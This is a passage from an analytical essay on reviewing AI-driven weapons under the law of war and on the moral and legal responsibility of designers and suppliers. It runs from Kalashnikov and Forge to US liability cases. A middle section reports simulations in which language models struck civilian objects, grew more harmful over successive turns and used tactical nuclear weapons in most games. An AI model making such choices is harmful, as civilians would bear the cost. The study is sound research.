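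Armies already rely on measured error rates for weapons whose individual shots they cannot predict. The Orkan's crew could use its firing table to estimate how large an area the rockets would cover, but not to explain why one rocket drifted left and the next drifted right. On this view, a reviewer should ask how often an AI weapon picks the wrong target and whether that rate is acceptable, without requiring an explanation of how billions of weights produced each choice. The ICRC's remark about swarms is too strong if it means that probabilities can never be good enough, since every unguided shell would fail the same test.

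A classifier's errors differ from a shell's misses, though. Shells scatter around the aim point, so most misses land near something the gunner meant to hit. A drone whose model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers will strike ambulances wherever it finds them, and a thousand drones running the same model may all make that mistake on the same day.

Rare errors also take a lot of testing to rule out. If an army runs *n* independent trials and sees no wrong strikes, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a weapon errs less than once in 1,000 engagements, it would need about 3,000 faultless trials in conditions that resemble the real fighting. To show the same for each of ten kinds of terrain, it would need about 30,000. The enemy will also try to make the fighting differ from the trials by using decoys, jamming and false signals. The ICRC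 points out that these pressures make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

Opacity is also a matter of degree. Engineers can examine parts of a model's internal workings, vary its inputs systematically, and read the reasoning it writes before it acts, though that reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. The ICRC partly accepts this point. Its proposed treaty ban applies to autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot *sufficiently* understand, predict and explain. But the ICRC sets no threshold, so a reviewer would have to decide how predictable a given weapon must be in a given place.

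Where a system is used can matter more than which model it uses. A hypothetical system correctly flags 99 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones. The table shows what happens if it encounters 10,000 vehicles and strikes every one it flags.

| Setting | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Civilian share of strikes |
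|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line, half the traffic military | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| City, one vehicle in 100 military | 100 | 9,900 | 99 | 99 | 50% |

The weapon and its error rates are the same in both rows. Half of its strikes in the city hit civilians. An army that kept it out of cities would cut that share fiftyfold without improving the model or learning more about how it works.

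This is the best reply to the argument from opacity, and the ICRC's account of current practice supports it. Armies mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places with no civilians or with barriers to keep them out. Many of the weapons stay in one spot, and almost all have an operator who watches them and can intervene. A ship's gun that fires at anything approaching at the speed of a missile has few ways to go wrong, even if nobody can fully explain its software. The ICRC says commanders can make the judgements it requires only under strict constraints of this kind. It would also like armies to use such weapons only against things that are military by nature, and it finds their use against people difficult or impossible to reconcile with the law.

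However, tight limits remove most of the reason for using a general-purpose model. A gun that shoots down missiles does not need a system that can also write and analyze documents. An army would want such a model in a weapon for confused situations that nobody wrote a target profile for, but the limits exclude those situations. A weapon using Claude could therefore be lawful where a much simpler program would work about as well, but would be hardest to defend where Claude offered the greatest advantage.

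### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have measured how language models choose targets, though only in games. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 as agents in 90 simulated crises, each several turns long, in three regions of the world. The researchers counted strikes on civilian and dual-use objects and gave each strike a value for expected civilian casualties.

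All three models attacked civilian objects in some of the simulations, with breach rates ranging from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also chose strikes with higher casualty values as a crisis went on, with the average rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Given these results, nobody should put any of these models in charge of a weapon, but the results are weaker evidence that a general-purpose model is indiscriminate by nature. The nearly fourfold gap between LLaMA and Gemini points to differences in training, as the gaps between models did in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises. The models were also commercial versions with no military preparation. An army could give its system a list of forbidden targets and add separate software to block strikes on them,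 and a reviewer would want to know how often such strikes still got through. The rise in harm over successive turns is more worrying, because it suggests that a short test would make a model look safer than it is over a long operation.

All three models are old by late-2026 standards. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the 21 games. This shows how readily the models escalate when they are in command, but it has little bearing on whether a commander could direct one of them at a particular radar station.

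### What a weapon review would examine

Claude on its own is a poor candidate for a weapon review. The ICRC lists four things that determine how well an autonomous weapon performs:

- whether the target profile, the description that triggers a strike, covers only military objectives;
- how accurately the sensors detect what the profile describes;
- how reliably the software and other technology turn that information into a strike;
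- how accurately the strike hits the target that the system has identified.

A bare model has no sensors or munition, and it has no target profile until somebody writes one. A reviewer given only the model could examine at most part of the target profile, so the review has to cover the configured system. Two drones might carry the same model weights. One uses the model to check whether a vehicle in a photograph matches a particular type of rocket launcher, and fires only if a separate radar reading confirms the match. The other gives the model a mission, a map and permission to attack whatever seems to be helping the enemy. The first drone could pass a review for use in open country, but the second should fail a review for use almost anywhere civilians live.

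Tests of the bare model are still worth doing, because habits that training leaves in the weights can reappear in every system built on them. The Pentagon already does some. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before they deploy it, without Anthropic's supervision. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with human ones and with earlier results. A reviewer could learn from this whether Claude reads a satellite image as well as an analyst does, but not what a drone would do with the reading.

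Michael had warned that Claude might "drift" as new data reached it. But Lin found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company has to train a whole new model to replace it. This would make a reviewer's job easier, because the army would use the same weights that the reviewer tested, and the ICRC's concern about weapons that learn during an attack does not apply to them. The rest of the system can still change. An agent's instructions, notes and summaries of its earlier work build up during a run, and the replays of Mythos 5's attack on a software project showed how much can depend on them. A reviewer should therefore test long runs as well as single decisions, and should repeat the review whenever the army changes the model, the sensors or the expected area of use.

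Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomy does not quite match the limit set by the law of war. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, and an agent that attacks the wrong network can fail the test on aim without killing anybody. A review of the configured system would also have to cover those operations, at least where the agent chose what to damage.

### Tools that only advise

Most military uses of language models do not involve a weapon that fires by itself. A decision-support tool sorts intelligence, suggests targets or drafts plans, and an officer decides what to do with the results.

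These tools are treated separately from weapons because a person decides whether to act on their output. An officer who receives a bad suggestion can check it against other intelligence, ask for a second opinion or reject it. The people who plan and decide on an attack already have a duty to verify the target, whether the suggestion came from a colleague, a spy or a computer. If the officer does not check, the law can treat that as a failure of precaution without classifying the tool as a weapon.

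This works only if the officer has enough time and information to disagree. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli army denied that the system identified targets on its own and said that analysts examined each one independently. If the magazine's account is right, the officers' approval added little, and Lavender and the officers together functioned much like a weapon that selects its own targets.

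A reviewer could therefore ask how often officers reject the tool's suggestions, how often they are right to do so, and what information they can see when they decide. If an officer never rejects a suggestion, the tool may be excellent, or the officer may have stopped checking. The distinction between advice and selection is still sensible, but an army can turn a tool that advises into one that selects without changing the software, by asking its staff to approve more targets per hour.

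### Whether a supplier could be guilty of a war crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to use "inherently indiscriminate" weapons, but only if states have banned them comprehensively and named them in an annex. States have never adopted such an annex, so the court's prosecutors would have to charge the use of a Claude-run weapon as some other crime, such as intentionally attacking civilians.

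A company cannot be a defendant, because Article 25 gives the court jurisdiction only over natural persons, but its managers or engineers could be, in principle. Article 25(3)(c) makes a person liable for assisting a crime, including by providing the means, if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. That purpose is hard to prove, since a business that sells to an army usually wants to be paid and is indifferent to the crimes, or even dismayed by them. Article 25(3)(d) fits a knowing supplier better, because it covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, if they know that the group intends to commit it.

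Two older cases show what such knowledge can look like. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz, because it found that he knew the SS was using it to kill people. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of a chemical it used to make mustard gas. Both products had ordinary industrial uses, but this did not help the sellers once the judges had found that they knew how the buyers were using them. The Dutch court acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide, however, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent.

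Tesch and van Anraat supplied people who meant to kill. With an unreliable AI weapon, the more likely disaster is that a commander aims at soldiers and the weapon kills civilians. Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and judges at the International Criminal Court have read it as excluding mere recklessness. The commander may therefore have committed no crime under the Statute, and if so, the supplier has not assisted one. The Yugoslav tribunal could convict Milan Martić more easily because its judges counted reckless attacks as wilful.

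A supplier's risk of criminal liability grows with what it learns. A manager who knows only that a model sometimes errs is far from liable. The risk is greater if the manager has seen reports that a particular unit keeps sending the weapon into crowded districts, knows that it will kill civilians there in the ordinary course of events, and ships the next version anyway. Going by Lin's findings, a company like Anthropic is less likely to have that knowledge, because it cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude. The United States has also not joined the Rome Statute, though the International Criminal Court claims jurisdiction over crimes on the territory of states that have.

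Anthropic has publicly warned that its model is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If it then supplied the model for them, it could hardly claim later that it did not know the model was unreliable for that use. The warning would not prove that anyone intended a crime, but it would give a prosecutor or civil claimant a dated record of what the company believed.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

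States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 they agreed to begin developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

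The experts can start from their 2023 report, in which they agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of complying with the law of war. They also listed ways for states to keep other systems within the law, including limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. This closely matches the reply that tight limits can restore control over an opaque weapon.

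The ICRC wants the new rules to go further and ban autonomous weapons whose effects, because of their design, "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". A ban limited to inherently indiscriminate weapons would mostly repeat existing law, and states could keep disagreeing about how many lawful uses a weapon needs to escape it. The ICRC's wording would give reviewers something more definite to investigate. It would also be harder for large neural networks to satisfy, because it joins the three requirements with "and", so a weapon that its users could predict but not explain might still be illegal. States that already trust tested error rates have good reason to resist this wording, and could propose a required level of predictability instead.

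Either version would apply only to autonomous weapons. Unless the experts extend the rules to decision-support tools, a treaty would not cover the intelligence analysis that Anthropic's contract terms allowed before the dispute began.

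## The Kalashnikov rifle and the moral responsibility of designers

Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle for the Soviet army in the 1940s. A few months before he died in December 2013, he wrote to Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church. According to Interfax's *Patriarch tells Kalashnikov he is not responsible for deaths of people killed* (2014), Kalashnikov asked whether he was responsible for the deaths of people shot with his rifle, "even if they were enemies". WGBH's *Letter Kalashnikov suffered remorse over rifle he invented* (2014) quotes him as calling his spiritual pain "unbearable". WGBH dates the letter to May 2012, but Kalashnikov gives his age as 93 in the letter, which fits 2013 better.

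Kirill answered that the "ill-intentioned people" who used the rifle to harm others were responsible, not its inventor. His spokesman, quoted by Independent Catholic News, said the Church supports people who create weapons to protect the fatherland. Kalashnikov had designed the rifle to defend his country, the spokesman added, "not so terrorists could use it in Saudi Arabia".

Kirill's answer covers only part of the question. Kalashnikov mentioned enemies, so he was also asking about soldiers shot by other soldiers, and in those cases the rifle did what he built it to do. Blaming people who misuse the rifle doesn't address those cases. The spokesman's appeal to national defence does, but only for wars that really are defensive.

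Like any good rifle, the AK-47 passes the legal tests of aim and effects, and the law of war does not prohibit its design. But WGBH puts sales at more than 100 million, and the buyers have included armies, guerrillas and terrorists, so the rifle is highly indiscriminate in the everyday sense. Victims have sued gun makers in American courts, but Kalashnikov was asking about moral blame rather than damages.

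### Whether artefacts are morally neutral

Kirill's answer resembles what philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that tools are neither good nor bad and that only their uses are. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended it in 2014, endorsing the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument in three steps:

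1. If an artefact contains values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify them by examining it.
2. Nobody can identify values by examining an artefact.
3. So an artefact contains no values, or contains them only in the trivial sense that people with values made it.

Pitt was partly answering Langdon Winner, who had argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that some objects enforce a political order. Winner's best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. He claimed that the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses in order to keep Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Pitt replied that the blueprint gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing on it marks the height as racist.

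Historians dispute Winner's account of Moses, so the bridges are weak evidence. Boaz Miller treats the story as true for the sake of argument, but he also gives a less contested example, city benches with high bars between the seats that stop homeless people from lying down. Most people who sit on the benches never notice what the bars are for, and he thinks this is part of why the bars work. If so, in the first step of his argument Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can see it.

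Boaz Miller challenges the second step with a test for whether an artefact embodies a value. It does if its function is value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. His clearest case, taken from the philosopher Eric Katz, is the furnaces of the Nazi death camps. They had extra chambers for speed and mixed the ashes of different bodies, which an ordinary crematorium would have no reason to do.

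The test is less decisive for the bench, because a city could say that the bars help elderly people stand up. A designer with something to hide can usually find a second justification, and somebody then has to judge whether it is reasonable.

The test gives a mixed result for the AK-47. Its automatic fire is there to kill people efficiently, and hunters and target shooters don't need it, so Pitt is wrong that the rifle is neutral with respect to killing. But nothing in its mechanism favours a defender over an invader, or a soldier over a murderer, so Pitt is right that it is neutral between these users.

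The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek goes further and argues that a gun changes the person holding it into a potential gunman. Boaz Miller, who carried an M-16 for about three years of military service, says it felt like "a heavy broomstick". He contrasts his experience with that of the educator Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero, and knew that he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Reactions this different are hard to attribute to the gun alone.

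Pitt also worried that people who deny that tools are neutral will blame their tools for their own actions. Boaz Miller answers that people use neutrality as an excuse too, since arms dealers say they only supply neutral tools, and Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, presented himself as a mere technician. Both are right that these are excuses, because whether a tool is neutral doesn't settle who is responsible. A pharmacist who sells poison to a man who has just said he will kill his wife is to blame even if the poison is neutral. So Kirill could not clear Kalashnikov just by pointing out that somebody else pulled the trigger.

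By Boaz Miller's test, a general-purpose model does not embody fraud just because it can write a persuasive letter, since that ability has many honest justifications. Its training to refuse certain requests does embody a value, because that training has hardly any justification except preventing harm. Two models with the same abilities can therefore differ morally as artefacts if only one has been trained to refuse such requests.

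### Forge's case against weapons research

The Australian philosopher John Forge has argued for years that designing weapons is wrong. His *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) starts from the fact that weapons researchers produce designs, which other people can turn into weapons again and again. A design can still be used after the weapons built from it have rusted. Enthusiasts still build the onager, a catapult more than two thousand years old, from the original plans.

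Forge compares Kalashnikov with the physicist Leo Szilard, who pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. By the time the American bombs were ready, it was clear that Germany had no bomb programme. Szilard and others proposed a demonstration on an uninhabited island, but the government bombed two Japanese cities instead.

Forge developed the argument further in an exchange with Jai Galliott, who works on the ethics of military technology. As set out by Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, it runs roughly as follows:

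1. It is wrong to harm people unless doing so prevents at least as much harm.
2. It is likewise wrong to provide new means of harming people unless there is good reason to think that this will prevent at least as much harm.
3. A weapons designer cannot know all the ways in which other people will use the design.
4. So she never has good enough reason to think that the design is justified, and she should not produce it.

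Forge doesn't accept that defensive weapons are an exception, because an aggressor also needs to defend himself. A missile shield, for example, can protect a country from retaliation after it strikes first. He doesn't exempt precise weapons either, because the added control over who dies is good only if the user chooses well. A guided bomb can help a pilot hit a bridge and spare the hospital next to it, but it can also help him hit the hospital.

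Galliott objects that this reasoning would also condemn cars, whose designers know that some people will die in car accidents. Forge replies by separating three kinds of purpose. The *primary purpose* of an artefact is what its designer designed it to do. A *derivative purpose* depends on the primary one, as when a soldier stops a fight by threatening to shoot. A *secondary purpose* is accidental, as when someone uses a rifle barrel as a vase. Forge holds that designers are always responsible for the primary purpose, which for a rifle is killing. A truck's primary purpose is hauling goods, so Forge does not hold its designer responsible when a terrorist drives it into a crowd.

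Forge does not blame Kalashnikov for every death, either. He says a designer is responsible for particular killings if she had reason to believe that people would use her weapon in the conflict where they occurred. Paul Mauser had no reason to believe that Nazi killing squads would carry his 1898 carbine in the Soviet Union. But later in the same exchange, Forge calls Kalashnikov partly responsible for the use of his rifle in East Germany in 1953, while admitting that Kalashnikov could not have foreseen it. The two statements are consistent only if Forge means that Kalashnikov was responsible for supplying the weapon but not for the shootings.

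The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. A designer who doesn't know how her weapon will be used cannot rule out bad uses. But the second step allows a weapon that prevents more harm than it causes overall, even if some of its uses are terrible. Forge switches to a stricter standard when he says that a designer cannot have good reason to expect *only* justified uses. He could answer that nobody can estimate the balance of harm over centuries. That is true, but it also means nobody can know that the balance is bad, so he needs a further reason to put the burden of proof on the designer.

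Forge's own example of a justified weapon, the T-34 tank, is more damaging to his argument. He accepts that Soviet factories were right to make T-34s to fight the Germans. But Soviet engineers had designed the tank before Germany invaded in June 1941, and the factories could not have built it without that earlier work. If the engineers acted wrongly, then a defence that Forge approves of depended on their wrongdoing.

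In 2007 Forge might have escaped this problem, because he still allowed weapons research under an immediate threat of aggression, provided that the researchers kept the patents and the state destroyed the leftover weapons. An earlier paper, *The Morality of weapons research*, had also stopped short of an absolute ban. By 2021 he had concluded that a moral person should not do such research at all. He says that if everyone agreed to a ban, there would be no such weapons. But an engineer decides only for herself and cannot make the enemy's engineers stop. Forge accepts that they may continue, because he thinks nobody is to blame for merely failing to prevent harm. Galliott does not accept this, and argues that capable designers may have a duty to build weapons with good safeguards before less scrupulous designers build worse ones.

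### A model designed for no particular purpose

Forge's reply about the truck works because everybody knows what trucks are for. The developer of a general-purpose model, however, can describe its primary purpose in at least two ways. If the purpose is to help people with honest work, writing a fraudulent email is a secondary purpose, like driving a truck into a crowd. If the purpose is to carry out whatever writing task the user sets, writing a fraudulent email is as much a part of the primary purpose as writing an honest one.

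The comparison with the truck also favours the developer too much. A driver who aims a truck at pedestrians is using it in a way no haulier does, but a fraudster may send a model exactly the same request as an honest bookkeeper, for a polite note asking a client to confirm some bank details. The fraudster's use is therefore not incidental to the model's design in the way that holding a flower is incidental to a rifle's.

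A scheme can't settle much if the developer can choose the verdict by choosing the description. Forge noticed the same problem with Kalashnikov, whose work could truthfully be described in two ways. Kalashnikov preferred to think that he had protected his country, but he acknowledged that he had also provided a means of killing innocent people.

It makes more sense to ask what the designer knew. In his 2007 article, Forge put his principle in terms of *knowingly* providing the means to harm, so we can apply it to models without settling their purpose. A company that has measured its model's hacking ability knows what it is supplying. But knowledge alone can't be enough for blame, since every maker of kitchen knives knows that a few buyers will stab somebody. It must also matter how much harm the designer foresees and what she does about it.

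### Intended and foreseen harm

Just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the law of war, has long dealt with harm that people foresee but do not intend. Lazar (2017) gives the usual rule that soldiers may kill noncombatants only unintentionally, and only if the harm is proportionate to the goals of the attack. Discrimination in this sense limits what soldiers may aim at, so an attack can be discriminate even if it kills civilians.

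Philosophers often explain the distinction between intended and foreseen harm with two bomber pilots who each expect to kill 50 civilians. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing that people living nearby will die. The other bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrender. If all the civilians survived, the first pilot's plan would still succeed, but the second pilot's would fail because it depends on their deaths. The doctrine of double effect may permit the first attack if the harm is proportionate, but it rules out the second. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), added that attackers must try to reduce the harm they foresee, even at some risk to themselves.

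The same test separates Kalashnikov from a chatbot developer. A rifle that could not kill enemy soldiers would have been a failure, so Kalashnikov intended those deaths, however justified he thought they were. He did not intend the murder of civilians. If every fraudster using a chatbot became honest overnight, its developer might lose a few subscriptions but nothing else it wanted, so the fraud is a foreseen side effect. This doesn't excuse the developer, because the harm must still be proportionate and the developer must still try to reduce it.

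Theorists also disagree about why discrimination matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes traditionalists who have sought firmer foundations for the rule in response to revisionist critics. Many revisionists hold that people lose their protection from attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, not by wearing a uniform. In Lazar's terms, a civilian who designs weapons is a noncombatant because he neither belongs to the armed forces nor takes a direct part in the fighting. On the revisionist view, someone who designs an aggressor's rifles could be more responsible for the threat than a conscript who never fires one.

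The doctrine of double effect fits designers imperfectly. A bomb explodes without anyone making a further choice after its release, but a rifle's designer leaves the decision to shoot to another adult. How much that decision reduces the designer's blame depends on how predictable it was. A company with millions of users can't say which of them will commit fraud, but it may be able to predict fairly well how many will, much as a car maker can predict how many brakes will fail.

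### Weapons held to be wrong in themselves

Some weapons are thought to be so bad that no good purpose could justify using them. Moralists call them *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. The usual reasons concern what the weapon does to people. Either it cannot discriminate between soldiers and civilians, as with plague, or it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, as with a laser built to blind soldiers permanently.

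Robert Sparrow gives a different kind of reason for a ban in *Robots and respect*, that autonomous weapons may fail to respect the enemy's humanity. He concedes that this argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, what counts as disrespect is largely a matter of convention. Sparrow still thinks this is enough to support a ban, though he considers the foundations weaker than other critics have claimed.

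A published reply to Sparrow, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the moral distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. The reply is persuasive about the weapons themselves, since an artilleryman shelling a trench 20 kilometres away shows his victims no more personal regard than a drone does. But whether an act is wrong can depend on convention, as with desecrating a corpse. Sparrow's argument could therefore survive if people do regard death by machine as degrading, though it might weaken as they got used to such weapons.

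None of these reasons shows that the AK-47 or a general-purpose model is evil in itself. Something evil in itself has no acceptable use. Boaz Miller thinks this is true of a death camp, which he says nobody should build even in an extreme emergency. A general-purpose model has many acceptable uses, although somebody could build it into a weapon that has no acceptable use.

### Responsibility for dual-use research

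Scientists have faced a similar problem with dual-use research. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mice by making them infertile reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus and produced a strain that killed even some vaccinated mice. Their method might have helped somebody make smallpox deadlier.

The philosopher Seumas Miller discusses such cases in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018). He treats preventing misuse as a collective responsibility, shared by researchers, their institutions and governments because none of them can prevent it alone. This is more realistic for AI than Forge's picture of a single designer, since hundreds of people may build a model and other companies then turn it into products. Galliott makes the related complaint that Forge leaves no room for degrees of responsibility. Forge answers that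 blame comes in degrees even though responsibility does not, which narrows their disagreement considerably.

When responsibility is shared, everybody may wait for somebody else to act. Sharing works better when each party has a definite task. For example, the company that trains a model can test it for dangerous abilities, and the company that hosts it can watch for abusive accounts. When people run downloaded copies at home, nobody can monitor their use for abuse.

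### One harmful use in 10,000

Suppose a designer expects one use in 10,000 to be harmful. The numbers in this example are invented. Each harmless use is worth $1 to the user. For $5 million a year, the designer could add a safeguard that stops half the harmful uses and doesn't affect the others.

With 100 uses, the chance of any harm is about 1 per cent. With 10,000 uses it is about 63 per cent, and with a million, harm is practically certain. A designer who sells to millions therefore can't describe the harm as a remote possibility, even though each customer is very unlikely to cause any.

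| Uses a year | Cost of each harmful use | Harmful uses | Total harm | Total benefit | Harm the safeguard would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $500 | 100 | $50,000 | $1 million | $25,000 |
| 1 billion | $500 | 100,000 | $50 million | $1 billion | $25 million |
| 1 million | $10 million | 100 | $1 billion | $1 million | $500 million |

Harm and benefit both grow in proportion to the number of uses, so their ratio is the same in the first two rows, but the case for the safeguard is stronger in the second. In the first row, the designer would spend $5 million to prevent $25,000 of harm, and could reasonably decide against it. In the second, the same $5 million would prevent $25 million of harm, and a designer who refuses to pay is at fault even though the product does far more good than harm. The harm prevented equals the cost of the safeguard at 200 million uses a year.

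The severity of the harm determines whether the designer should release the product at all. With these numbers, the harm outweighs the benefit once each harmful use costs more than about $10,000. In the third row, each harmful use costs $10 million, roughly the value that American regulators put on preventing a death. Even with the safeguard, $500 million of harm would remain against a benefit of $1 million. If the designer discounted the harm because other people chose to do it, she would have to discount it about a thousandfold to break even without the safeguard.

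Filters also block some harmless requests, so the cost of a safeguard grows with use. If this one blocked 1 per cent of harmless requests, it would cost users another $10 million a year in the second row and still be worth having. At 2 per cent, the total cost would reach $25 million and cancel out the gain.

Adding up benefits and harms in dollars leaves out who is harmed. *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) describes a reading of just war theory on which a war is proportionate if its total benefits, of whatever type, even slightly exceed its total harms. By that standard, a million people who each save a dollar could outweigh a pensioner who loses her house. Few people would accept this in a war, and it is no more appealing in a product, especially if the pensioner never used it. A designer therefore needs benefits to exceed harms by a wider margin when the harm falls on people who don't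 use the product or when money cannot repair it.

The estimate of one in 10,000 may also be wrong. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the safeguard in the second row would prevent only $2.5 million of harm and no longer pay for itself. If it were one in 1,000, the safeguard would prevent $250 million. A company that hosts its model can check the estimate against its logs and revise its decision, whereas Kalashnikov had no way to track how people used his rifle.

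## Video recorders, file sharing and guns in US courts

American judges have had to decide when the maker of a product must pay for what its users do with it. This is a question of secondary liability, or legal responsibility for a wrong that somebody else commits. Different rules cover harm from a product's own defects. The leading cases on secondary liability concern video recorders, file-sharing software, social media, guns and internet connections. The Supreme Court sided with the supplier in four of the five.

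### The Betamax and the rule on staple goods

Sony's Betamax was a home video recorder with a timer, so its owner could record a programme while out of the house. In 1976 Universal Studios and Walt Disney sued Sony because some owners were recording the studios' films from television. The studios asked for nothing from the owners. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four.

The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so Justice Stevens (1984) borrowed a rule from patent law in *Sony Corporation of America et al. v. Universal City Studios, Inc*. Under that rule, someone who knowingly sells a part made specially for infringing a patent is liable as a contributory infringer, but someone who sells a "staple article", an ordinary product with other substantial uses, is not. The Supreme Court had said in 1912 that making sellers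 of ordinary products liable would "block the wheels of commerce". For example, if salt merchants had to pay whenever a customer copied a patented way of making soap with salt, the inventor would in effect control the sale of salt, which he did not invent.

The staple rule also governs how intent is proved. In its later opinion in *MGM v. Grokster*, the Court explained that if an article is "good for nothing else" but infringement, judges may presume that its seller intended infringement. Selling an article that has substantial lawful uses does not by itself prove that intent.

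The Betamax case therefore depended on how people used their recorders. Each side had surveyed several hundred owners in 1978. Both surveys found that most owners mainly recorded programmes to watch once later and then erase, which the judges called time-shifting. A substantial number had also built up libraries of tapes.

Stevens gave two reasons for treating time-shifting as lawful. The first was that many copyright holders did not mind it. Sport made up 7.3 per cent of all Betamax use, and the professional leagues testified that they had no objection. An educational station in Los Angeles allowed some home taping of 62 of the 107 programmes in its guide. Universal and Disney owned well under 10 per cent of television programming and could not speak for other copyright holders. The second was that private time-shifting was fair use, an exception in copyright law, even when the copyright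 holder objected. The studios had admitted that it had not harmed them so far.

He concluded that the Betamax was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", so Sony was not liable for selling it. He did not say how much lawful use counts as substantial, and the word "capable" lets a court also consider uses that have not yet developed.

### Grokster and the promotion of infringement

Two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. A statistician working for the film and record companies found that copyrighted works made up nearly 90 per cent of the files on one of the networks. People had downloaded the software more than 100 million times. The lower courts still ruled for Grokster and StreamCast. The software had lawful uses, such as sharing Shakespeare or music that bands gave away, and the companies did not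 know who was copying what because the files never passed through a central server.

In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that result. It held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, whatever else the device can do. Under the staple rule, judges may not infer bad intent from the product alone, but they may consider other evidence of it.

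Justice Souter, writing for the Court, found plenty of evidence that both companies intended to encourage infringement. Both had pursued former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that was being sued for copyright infringement. In a draft advertisement, StreamCast asked what people would do to get around a shutdown of Napster. Its chief technology officer wrote that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued". Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as copying increased. Souter treated the missing filters and the advertising income as supporting evidence, and said that neither would be enough alone.

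The Court sent the case back instead of imposing liability itself. Grokster settled later that year and closed its service, and StreamCast lost in 2006.

Six of the justices also argued about whether the software's distributors would have escaped liability without the evidence of intent. Justice Ginsburg, joined by two others, thought the evidence of lawful use was mostly anecdotal, and that even a large number of lawful copies could be a tiny share of the total. Justice Breyer, also joined by two others, replied that about 10 per cent of the files seemed lawful by the studios' own figures. He said that in the Betamax case only about 9 per cent of recordings were of programmes whose owners had agreed to taping. This comparison is too favourable to Grokster, because the 9 per cent leaves out all the time-shifting that Stevens had found to be fair use. Breyer's better point was that lawful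 file sharing was likely to grow. The other three justices took no side, so the Court has never set a figure for "substantial".

### Social media companies and gun makers

In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American statute that makes people liable for aiding and abetting an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". According to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family alleged that the companies had knowingly let the group recruit and raise funds on their platforms, and that their recommendation algorithms had helped it do so.

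In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It described aiding and abetting as conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. Judges weigh help and knowledge together, so the slighter the help, the stronger the evidence of a guilty mind must be. The companies' help was very remote from the attack. The family did not allege that anyone had planned it on the platforms, or even that the gunman had used them. The algorithms were "agnostic" and matched any content with any user likely to watch it. The companies' relationship with the Islamic State was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", like their relationship with a billion other users.

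The Court contrasted the social media companies with Linda Hamilton, who in an older case had lived with a burglar and laundered the goods he stole. She was liable even for a murder he committed during one burglary, because every burglary relied on her help and violence was a foreseeable result. The companies had done nothing comparable for the Islamic State.

The Court left open some harder cases. A platform might be liable if it deliberately promoted one terrorist group's content. So might a company with "such dangerous wares" that selling them to terrorists would amount to aiding a foreseeable attack. The Court cited a 1943 decision about a drug distributor that had mailed morphine to an illicit operation in far larger amounts than normal. The quantity revealed the purpose, as it can with a stockpile of chemicals.

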